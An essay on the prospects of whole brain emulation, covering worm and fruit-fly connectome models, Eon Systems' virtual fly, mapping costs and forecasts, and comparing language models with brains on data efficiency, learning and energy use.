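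Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their 2008 roadmap after a workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology. It has three stages:

1. Scan the preserved brain finely enough to show the smallest parts that matter.
2. Interpret the images. Besides tracing the wiring, software identifies each type of cell, estimates the numbers that a model needs, such as the strength of each synapse, and stores everything in a database.
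3. Simulate the parts in the database, and connect them to a simulated body and surroundings.

A more detailed emulation needs a finer scan. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from programs that imitate thinking in general terms down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that include the chemistry inside each cell. For these levels, participants thought each point in the scan should measure 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

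The plan relies on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone emulating an old computer can track its bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them, because small differences in current do not change the bits. Brains may have a similar level, below which the details do not affect behaviour. If brains have no such level, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

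They also ranked degrees of success, starting with the scan and then the database. Next comes a "functional" emulation, which would produce basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep or wakefulness. An emulation at the level above would show the species' full range of behaviour and learning, and one at the level after that would reproduce a particular animal or person, including most of its memories. For the fly, researchers have the scan and a large part of the database.

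### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so it seems the obvious place to start. Gerry Rubin, a biologist who later helped lead the fly mapping, was a student at the Cambridge laboratory that mapped the worm. He recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that by 1971 the laboratory had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons automatically. After about two years the researchers gave up on it and traced the cells on photographic prints with coloured markers. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the map in 1986.

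Forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues report that some models combining the worm's wiring with a simulated body reproduce specific behaviours. No model does everything a worm does, and most of the missing data are of kinds the 1986 map could not contain. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts or whether it excites or inhibits. Most of the worm's neurons also send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, so standard spiking models are a poor fit for them.

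Worm neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton switched on worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded how other neurons responded. The wiring diagram predicted these responses poorly, partly because some signals did not travel along the wiring.

This is strong evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, at least for worms. It is weaker evidence against emulation, since modellers could add the missing measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to stimulate and record the worm's neurons systematically until researchers know how each one responds to its inputs. This is realistic because the worm has only 302 neurons.

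### A fly brain with one fitted constant

The fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a very simple model of its brain has worked surprisingly well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built this simulation from a slightly earlier version of the map by FlyWire, a Princeton-led project. That version had 127,400 neurons, while the finished map, published in October 2024, has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

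Every cell in it is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and all of them have identical properties. The voltage *v* of each neuron follows

*dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T*

*dg/dt = −g/τ*

*V₀* is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and *T* is 20 milliseconds, the time the neuron takes to lose most of its charge. The input *g* fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds. When a neuron spikes, the *g* of each neuron it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

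0.275 millivolts × number of synapses

The change in voltage is positive if the sending neuron excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. Software had predicted whether each sender was excitatory or inhibitory from the appearance of its synapses. A neuron spikes when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts.

A spike that arrives through 100 synapses raises the voltage by at most 4.3 millivolts, which isn't enough to reach the threshold. By the same equations, a resting neuron needs signals through about 160 synapses at once to fire.

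Shiu and colleagues fitted only the 0.275 and took all the other numbers from the map or from earlier work on flies. They chose 0.275 so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly extends to eat.

The researchers could then check the model's predictions in living flies. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can start feeding. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them activated MN9. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when the researchers shuffled the strengths at random.

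The model's most impressive prediction was that taste neurons known as Ir94e inhibit feeding. Scientists had thought that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated them with light in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water. The model also correctly predicted that activating them would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar water.

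The team had used feeding to set the constant, so grooming was a separate test. A fly cleans its antennae when dust or movement disturbs them, because touch-sensitive neurons activate a small grooming circuit. The model identified the circuit's main neurons from the wiring. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of these main neurons, through 103 and 78 synapses, but the model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly. Recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel out the second group's signal, but nobody has tested that explanation yet.

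Overall, 91% of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. That figure overstates the model's skill, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen in which most neurons had no effect. Only 14 of the 106 cell types made flies lift the proboscis, so someone who always guessed "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right for 95% of the cell types, which is probably the source of the 95% accuracy that Futurism later reported. It identified 10 of the 14 and wrongly picked one other, which is much better than guessing. Its accuracy on the predictions outside the screen was 84%.

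All the model's neurons are silent until the modellers stimulate some of them, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. In a living fly, many neurons are always active, and switching off an inhibitor can release a behaviour. The model missed at least one neuron that probably works this way, and another that seems to use neuropeptides. It has also not reached the roadmap's "functional" level, because a brain that is inactive until stimulated is neither asleep nor awake.

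### A trained model of fly vision

A model can also learn the values that a wiring diagram leaves out. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a network with the wiring of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Its neurons do not spike, because many real neurons in this area do not.

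The researchers assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike and that a synapse between two given types always has the same strength. These assumptions left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They then used backpropagation to adjust those numbers until the network could detect motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. They did not give it any recordings from flies.

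The best trained networks agreed with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. They typically predicted correctly whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or darker. They also identified the two families of neurons known to be the first to respond to movement in a particular direction.

Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted responses to brightness well but responses to movement badly. Trained networks whose wiring specified only which types of neuron connect also did badly.

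Training did not always lead to the right answer. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks, which fell into three groups according to how one type of motion detector behaved. The detector responded to upward motion in the first group, as it does in flies, to downward motion in the second, and to neither in the third. The groups' average errors on the film clips were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group had the lowest error, but it beat the next group by less than half of one percent, so someone studying a less familiar circuit would need recordings to be confident about which group was correct.

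Shiu's model covers nearly the whole brain and treats every cell the same, while Lappalainen's covers one system and fits each type of cell separately. The second method may be closer to what larger emulations will need, but it requires modellers to know what the circuit is for. Motion detection is an obvious training task for a fly's visual system, but it is much harder to choose one for a piece of human cortex.

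### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the video showed "a copy of a biological brain" making a body move, and he thought emulating a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind". The company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

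Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published on 10 March, is much more cautious. The company had joined together existing parts. The brain was Shiu's model, and Shiu himself now worked at Eon. Lappalainen's model provided the vision. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that researchers in Lausanne had built. The parts worked together in a loop:

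1. Contact with virtual food or dust activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converted it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. The body's own controllers turned these instructions into leg movements for 15 milliseconds, which changed what the fly sensed next.

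In step 4, controllers that engineers had trained separately to imitate real flies coordinated the six legs. The brain model only influenced speed and direction. In a real fly, much of the leg coordination happens in the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which is missing from the FlyWire map.

The connection between the brain and the body was also crude. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, but Eon used only a handful. Eon's engineers manually chose how strongly each one would affect the body. They described the visual input as "somewhat decorative" because it barely influenced what the simulated fly did. The simulated fly also could not learn and was never hungry or full.

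Eon's engineers wrote that their results did not yet prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. This fair description is hard to reconcile with the claim that only scale separates this fly from a mouse. No one has the wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain, and a mouse relies on learning far more than a fly does.

An earlier virtual fly had a body that looked realistic without any brain model. Janelia Research Campus' *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how it walked and flew under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies. Janelia, a biology institute in Virginia, built the virtual fly with Google DeepMind.

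### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, biologists at the University of Washington replied with a deliberately absurd experiment, The Transmitter reported. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body. Sensors in the fly's legs stimulated the worm's neurons. An artificial network read the worm's motor neurons and moved the legs, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network until the legs moved like those of real flies. eLife published a reviewed version of the paper in August.

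The fly walked very realistically, even though the worm's wiring could not have contained any instructions for walking, since worms have no legs. The trained network had learned to walk by using whatever signals it received. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues concluded that a model can behave like an animal without resembling it inside. eLife rated the evidence as solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

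Their argument applies directly to the walking in Eon's video, which would have looked good with almost any brain attached. It applies less to feeding and grooming, because Shiu and colleagues had tested those circuits against living flies before anyone gave the model a body. The sphinx also does not show that wiring is useless. Modellers can test what the wiring contributes by scrambling it and seeing whether performance drops, as Shiu's team did for feeding. Other researchers have since trained a walking controller that passes signals through the fly's wiring, and it needed less practice to learn than controllers with rewired or random connections.

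### The male fly map and the games it played

In June 2026 teams from Harvard and Princeton published a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons, so modellers can now include the nerve cord. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reports that many behaviours depend on local circuits near the body parts involved rather than on a central hub in the brain. This makes the missing nerve cord a more serious gap in Eon's model.

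On 3 September, Janelia, Google and their partners published a second map of this kind. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map contains about 166,700 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Scientists can compare it with the female maps to look for circuits behind courtship and fighting.

Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. One fed frames from the shooting game *Doom* into the fly's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the player. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons whenever the player took damage, to teach the network to avoid damage. Another programmer had the model steer Mario, who often ran into walls.

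The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) he explains that most did not run a full loop from the senses through the wiring to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned one song and could not play others, so it hardly used what it saw. In other cases, programmers had added a flexible trained network on top of the wiring map or used backpropagation to change the strengths of its connections. This made the fly's wiring irrelevant to the result, much as the worm's was in the sphinx.

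Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations but insisted that nobody had uploaded a fly. Getting the full loop to work with the map's own connections is still a research problem, but researchers can now attempt it for walking because the nerve cord has been mapped.

### What a connectome leaves out

Most fly models treat the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. According to Mineault, this leaves out details such as how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, and each neuron's electrical properties. The images used to make the fly maps also do not show gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Neuropeptides are missing too, as in the worm, and so are the effects of hunger, hormones and recent experience.

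Two neurons with the same wiring can therefore behave differently, and an electron microscope would not show why. Passive recordings often cannot explain the difference either, so *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining the wiring diagram with experiments that stimulate chosen neurons. In its model of the fly brain, small groups of neurons worked almost independently. If the same is true of living flies, experimenters could study one group at a time.

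Flies are also an unusually favourable case. Mineault points out that their wiring varies little from one fly to the next and determines much of their behaviour, whereas much of the mammalian cortex gets its function from learning. Modellers can therefore combine data from many flies, as Shiu and Lappalainen did. Someone who wants to emulate a particular person cannot fill gaps in that person's wiring diagram with data from other people, because the differences between people's synapses include their memories. Good results in flies therefore support the roadmap's "species" level much more than its individual level.

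No leading AI company uses a fly's wiring in its models yet. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team in Lisbon worked on the male map, suggests in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly's architecture could inspire more efficient artificial systems. This is still only a hope, and it would be brain-inspired AI rather than emulation.

### The cost of a mouse or a human brain

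Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron and recent larval zebrafish maps roughly $100. The table shows what mapping larger brains would cost at both prices.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $16,500 each | Cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | $5 million | $30,000 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | $2.3 billion | $14 million |
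| Mouse | 70 million | $1.2 trillion | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | $1.4 quadrillion | $8.6 trillion |

At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about as much as a very large physics experiment, and mapping a human brain would cost more than a quarter of what the US economy produces in a year. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the price to about one cent per neuron.

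Even the $7 billion is probably too low at present, because mouse neurons are far larger and more branched than those of a baby fish. FlyWire's proofreaders spent 33 person-years on the first version of their map, roughly half an hour per neuron. In the MICrONS map of mouse cortex, correcting a single output fibre takes a full-time proofreader about a week. At $1,000 a week in wages, proofreading alone would cost ten times the $100 in the table.

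Storing the images would be expensive, but not enough to rule out scanning a whole brain. The MICrONS images take up two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) for about a cubic millimetre of tissue. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres needs a million terabytes, and a human brain of 1.2 to 1.4 litres needs 2.4 to 2.8 billion. At $15 a terabyte, disks would cost $15 million for the mouse and about $40 billion for the human. Researchers could also discard most of the images after tracing the cells. A list of 10¹⁵ synapses, at ten bytes each, would fill only ten petabytes.

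The cost per neuron has fallen mainly because of AI. For the male fly, International Business Times explains, one neural network filled in the narrow gaps between blocks of tissue, and another traced each neuron by filling the space inside its membrane. People once did this tracing with coloured pens, but now they mainly correct the networks' mistakes. These corrections are the largest remaining cost, which would fall if the networks made fewer mistakes.

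Expansion microscopy could reduce it in a different way. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly, so an ordinary light microscope can show synapses that were too small to see before. Light microscopes also show coloured labels, which electron microscopes do not, so the same scan can reveal which proteins each synapse contains, which is some of the information a connectome leaves out.

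The labels can also help with proofreading. If each neuron produces its own random combination of marker proteins, software can recognise two separated pieces of one cell by their matching "barcode". Zanichelli and colleagues think this approach may be cheaper than electron microscopy for mammals, but nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain by either method.

These tools are nanotechnology only in the broad sense. Sandberg and Bostrom expected molecular manufacturing, if achieved, to speed up emulation, but their roadmap did not depend on it, and researchers made the fly maps without it.

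### Forecasts for human emulation

Few people have published a date for human brain emulation and explained their reasoning. In 2013 Eth, Juan-Carlos Foust and Brandon Whale judged that it would probably arrive within fifty years, but thought that one of the greatest uncertainties was whether anyone would develop nanoscale neural probes.

A year later, Sandberg (2014) published *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, which simulated many futures with different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and recorded when emulation arrived in each. It found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if emulation is feasible at all. Emulation usually needed less biological detail in the futures where it came early, and computing power was more likely to be a problem in those where it came late.

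The condition "if it is feasible" is important because the model could not test scale separation. Results since then suggest that scanning and measurement will delay emulation more than computing will. The price per neuron fell about 165-fold in the four decades after the worm map, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, mapping a human brain would cost $1 billion in the 2090s. Two prices are very weak evidence of a trend, and AI tracing could easily speed up the decline. But a map is only the first stage, and Eon's plan to emulate a mouse by 2028 would require a complete mouse map, which nobody has begun to produce at full scale.

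Funding and the number of researchers could change these dates more than any single invention. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They recommend that the field produce a convincing emulation of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fly, using wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals, before anyone funds the emulation of a mammal.

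## Language models and the claim that brain science is still needed

While biologists were mapping the fly's brain, AI companies trained language models that write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and hold conversations. These models are the best evidence against the strong claim, because their developers used no brain map, nanoscale probe or molecular computer. The models' basic unit, the artificial neuron, came from brain science, but the developers used little that neuroscientists have discovered since the 1980s.

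### From predicting text to solving problems

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by DeepSeek on two of its models, describes how it trained them:

1. Backpropagation trains a transformer to predict the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, so a probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The larger model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, learned from 33 trillion tokens.
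2. Separate copies of the model then practise on good examples from one field, such as mathematics or coding.
3. Reinforcement learning improves each copy further. The copy answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. If one answer in four earns a score of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the good answer counts as +0.75 and the others as −0.25.
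4. A single model learns to imitate all the specialists.

Results from 2026 show how far methods like these have advanced. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The figure for GPT-4 was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and most employers would want a success rate higher than 50%.

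FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. The later figure comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. The benchmark supplies problems with answers that a program can check, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which questions are worth asking, as mathematicians have to.

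ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, so the result depends heavily on the software used with the model.

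Language models still have trouble with open-ended research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents had done all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but they fit the view that language models still lack some human abilities. Critics who hold this view think brains may have something that the models are missing.

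### How much language a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than a language model needs. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Michael C. Frank (2026) puts the upper limit on what a child has heard by the age of three at 30 to 40 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, and puts the training data for Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, at 15 trillion tokens.

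| Comparison | Words heard | Training tokens | Tokens per word heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old and DeepSeek's larger model | 40 million | 33 trillion | 825,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old and DeepSeek's larger model | 100 million | 33 trillion | 330,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old and Llama 3 | 100 million | 15 trillion | 150,000 |

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give more than five. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that one word can produce several tokens, so token counts and word counts differ. At the usual rough rate of three English words for every four tokens, the first figure in the last column falls to about 620,000.

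The comparison is also unfair to the models in one way, because no three-year-old can write software or explain chemistry. It also leaves out what children see. In 2024 LeCun estimated that the two million nerve fibres from a child's eyes each carry about ten bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes over roughly the first four years (16,000 waking hours), or by his estimate 50 times the text used to train the largest language models. But children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason, so vision cannot account for the whole difference.

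Frank looked for a cause in the way children learn. He used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. His model gives the odds that a child says a particular word as

ln(odds) = *ξ* + *κ* ln(*t/a₀*) + ln *H* − *δ*

where *ξ* is the child's basic efficiency, *t* is age, *a₀* is a reference age, *H* is a constant for waking hours and *δ* is the word's difficulty. If *κ* is 1, everything a child hears counts equally, and the odds rise by 10% between 20 and 22 months. Frank's estimates of *κ* ran from 10.6 to 13.3. With a *κ* of 11, the odds almost triple in those two months, because 1.1¹¹ is about 2.9. Older children therefore need to hear a word far fewer times before they use it.

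He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their *κ* stayed around 1, so they did not get better at learning as they trained. Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. If most of the improvement comes from a maturing brain, it may be weak evidence about which learning algorithm the brain uses. He also notes that his evidence is a statistical fit, and that parents report the words a child says, which don't exactly match the words the child knows.

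Other researchers have tried to close the gap by restricting the data. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, invite teams to train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million. The 2026 rules let models reread their text, up to a total of ten times its word count. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. With more data, these models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. This is some evidence that the ordinary speech a child hears contains enough information for an existing method to learn grammar. Learning meaning may require a better method, or just the sights and actions that transcripts leave out.

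### Learning after training, and the energy it takes

People also keep learning throughout their lives. Microsoft's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* mentions an example from the work of Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-inspired AI company Numenta. Someone who repairs a basement step that has always been a few inches off comes to expect the new height after a few trips. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training, and *DeepSeek-V4* mentions learning during use only as a possible future development.

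Companies can train a model further on its own experience, but Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, doubts that this will be enough. He argues that a model trained on its own conclusions will also reinforce its mistakes, which will lead to more. One reply is that a company could collect the experience of a million copies, check it, and use it to train the next model. That should work for programming, where tests reveal many errors, but less well for running a business, where the results of a decision may take years to appear.

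The brain's low energy use is another sign that it does something better, at least during learning. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. A common rule allows six operations per token for each parameter a model uses. DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, so its first stage of training took about

6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

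On H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, this would use about 5 million kilowatt-hours, the amount 900 brains use in thirty years. The total leaves out cooling, reinforcement learning and failed experiments.

Once trained, a model can use less energy than a brain to write text. Even if the chips were ten times less efficient when generating text, each token would take less than 2 joules, while the brain of a person typing 40 words a minute uses 30 joules per word. Models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens before a short answer, which can cancel that advantage. A company also needs to train the model only once, however many copies it runs.

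### Byrnes on a simpler learning algorithm

Byrnes thinks human-level AI will need an algorithm more like the brain's, which nobody has discovered yet. In 2025 he made Bostrom's point about the uniform cortex and Kurzweil's about the small genome, and added that this one brain design lets people invent farming, science and rockets. He guesses that such an algorithm could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computation needed to train language models in 2022. He hopes nobody finds such an algorithm soon, because he expects the result to be very dangerous.

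His test for human-level AI is whether a system could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He doubts that language models will ever pass it, because they struggle most in areas that people have written little about. But in early 2026 he conceded that their progress would probably have surprised him, and he withdrew the word "plateau" because the models keep improving in many respects.

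Critics object that someone should have found such a powerful algorithm by now, given the billions of dollars spent on AI. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can take a long time to discover, as simple proofs in mathematics sometimes do. His critics also point out that Mamba and several other designs perform only about as well as transformers, which suggests that scale matters more than design. But those designs all learn by predicting text with backpropagation, so they may share a weakness.

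Small groups can now afford to look for the algorithm. Cotra estimates a human lifetime's computation at 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs between one and two million dollars at about $2 an hour for an H100. If Byrnes is right, a discovery is therefore more likely now than it was ten years ago, and each further year without one is some evidence against his view.

### Marblestone on built-in rewards

Adam Marblestone, who led the 2013 study of the physical limits on brain recording, thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to the goals that guide the brain's learning. In the Dwarkesh Patel interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he contrasts the one simple goal a language model is trained for, predicting the next token, with the many goals evolution may have built into the brain. Different goals could apply to different brain regions and switch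 on at different ages, like a curriculum.

He takes his account of how this might work largely from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, which includes the brainstem and the hypothalamus:

1. The steering part has simple senses of its own. When something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, it makes the person flinch and treats this as a bad outcome.
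2. Some neurons in the learning part practise predicting the flinch from anything the person sees, hears or thinks.
3. Because they can draw on everything the person knows, they eventually respond to the word "spider" as well.
4. Their prediction then acts as a reward or punishment in situations that evolution never encountered.

Marblestone finds some support for the theory in catalogues of mouse brain cells, which show many more unusual cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex. A circuit that works without learning probably needs special cells with their own wiring instructions, whereas the cortex can repeat one general pattern. But the catalogues don't show what rewards the cells provide.

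Byrnes does not strongly claim that language models can't reach human level, and he accepts that they learned language without human social instincts. He studies the steering part of the brain mainly to find out how people come to care about one another, which might help engineers build AI that does the same. Brain science could therefore help make AI safe even if capable AI can be built without it.

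Patel asked whether a brain map would arrive in time to be useful. Marblestone said the map would matter little if AI transforms the world within a few years, but he thinks ten years is more likely. He said that in ten years, a concentrated effort costing hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars could map a whole mouse brain, the steering part of a human brain, and the brains of several other mammals.

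### LeCun and the new laboratories

LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025, has long argued that language models alone cannot reach human-level intelligence, as eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* reports. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, plans to build "world models", which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

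Data Phoenix names LeCun's method as the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. One network converts the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, *s*, and another converts the hidden part into a second list, *s′*. A third network, *P*, tries to predict the second list from the first, and training reduces

‖*P*(*s*) − *s′*‖²

The system can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf moves in the wind. It could also succeed in training without learning anything useful, by turning every video into the same list of numbers, so its designers have to add something to prevent this.

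LeCun's method trains by backpropagation and needs no brain measurements. So far it has also needed a lot of data. V-JEPA 2, the version Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as the young child in LeCun's example had been awake. More encouragingly, it then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to plan simple movements.

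Other new laboratories have made data efficiency their main aim. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026. According to The Decoder, the company claims that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, about the same range as in the table above. It is considering new training goals and may give up gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights that backpropagation makes possible. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, is raising money for a similar company called Core Automation. Astera has started a project based on the work of the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who wants to build vision systems that assume from the start that objects have surfaces and can hide one another.

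Astera's project comes closest to using neuroscience directly. The other projects treat people mainly as proof that it is possible to learn from little data. If they succeed without new facts about the brain, they will have shown that language models were missing something, but that engineers could find it on their own.

### Prompts, scale and evolution

Language models can already learn quickly, but what they learn this way is temporary. A model can often apply new material in its prompt at once, without changing its weights. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a dictionary and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. DeepSeek's models accept a million tokens at a time, which is roughly 750,000 words, or about as many as a talkative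 family says to a child in a month.

Slow training on trillions of tokens therefore produces a model that learns fast. Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after far more training data than any child receives, so the ability does not close the gap in his study. But it does weaken the claim that language models can't learn from a few examples. They lack a reliable way to keep what they learned once the prompt is gone, although they can save notes and reread them later.

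Supporters of scaling reply that inefficient learning is acceptable if there is enough data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable text, about nine times what DeepSeek used. Reinforcement learning also lets models learn from practice instead of human-written text, as long as a program can check the results. This reply is convincing for mathematics and coding but weaker for skills with few records and slow feedback, such as managing a restaurant, where a person may still learn more from a few years of experience than a model can from text.

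Another reply is that children do not start from nothing, since evolution "trained" their brains over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a language model's first stage of training corresponds to evolution, and learning from the prompt corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime. But the genome holds only 750 megabytes, which is too little to pass on as much knowledge as a model gains in that first stage. The parameters of DeepSeek's larger model take up about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each, more than a thousand times as much.

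Patel and Marblestone think evolution could instead have passed on a good learning algorithm and a list of rewards, which would take up little space. That answers the objection about size, but it is also compatible with Byrnes's view, because he thinks AI is missing short instructions of this kind. Evolution took an enormous number of lives to find them. Engineers might find something equivalent much faster, by studying brains or by trial and error, and the success of language models makes trial and error look more promising.

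### When AI comes first

Some people now expect human-level AI to come before the great advances in neuroscience and nanotechnology, and to cause them. Kurzweil's revised timetable has this order. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of Marblestone's co-authors in 2013, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly by inventing better tools for measuring and changing the activity of neurons. He expected it to help cure most mental illness.

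Amodei expected some research to speed up less than the rest, because experiments on living things take time and some data are hard to get however clever the researcher is. He thought whole brain emulation was almost certainly possible in principle but would probably take longer than the five to ten years his forecast covered. In his account, emulation arrives well after human-level AI, which it was once supposed to produce.

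AI already helps neuroscientists trace neurons and predict how they respond. Frank also used Anthropic's Claude Code for more ordinary work, writing code and running simulations for the study in which language models compared badly with children. None of this comes close to speeding up the whole field tenfold.

Neuroscientists' theories have also become useful for studying AI. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, but a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, which lets people report it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives adjusting one's posture as an example of processing that goes unnoticed, and planning a shopping trip as an example of processing that people are aware of.

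Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar inside language models. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that finds internal patterns a model is ready to put into words. These patterns behaved like the contents of a workspace. The model could report them, hold them in mind on request, and use them in reasoning steps it did not write out.

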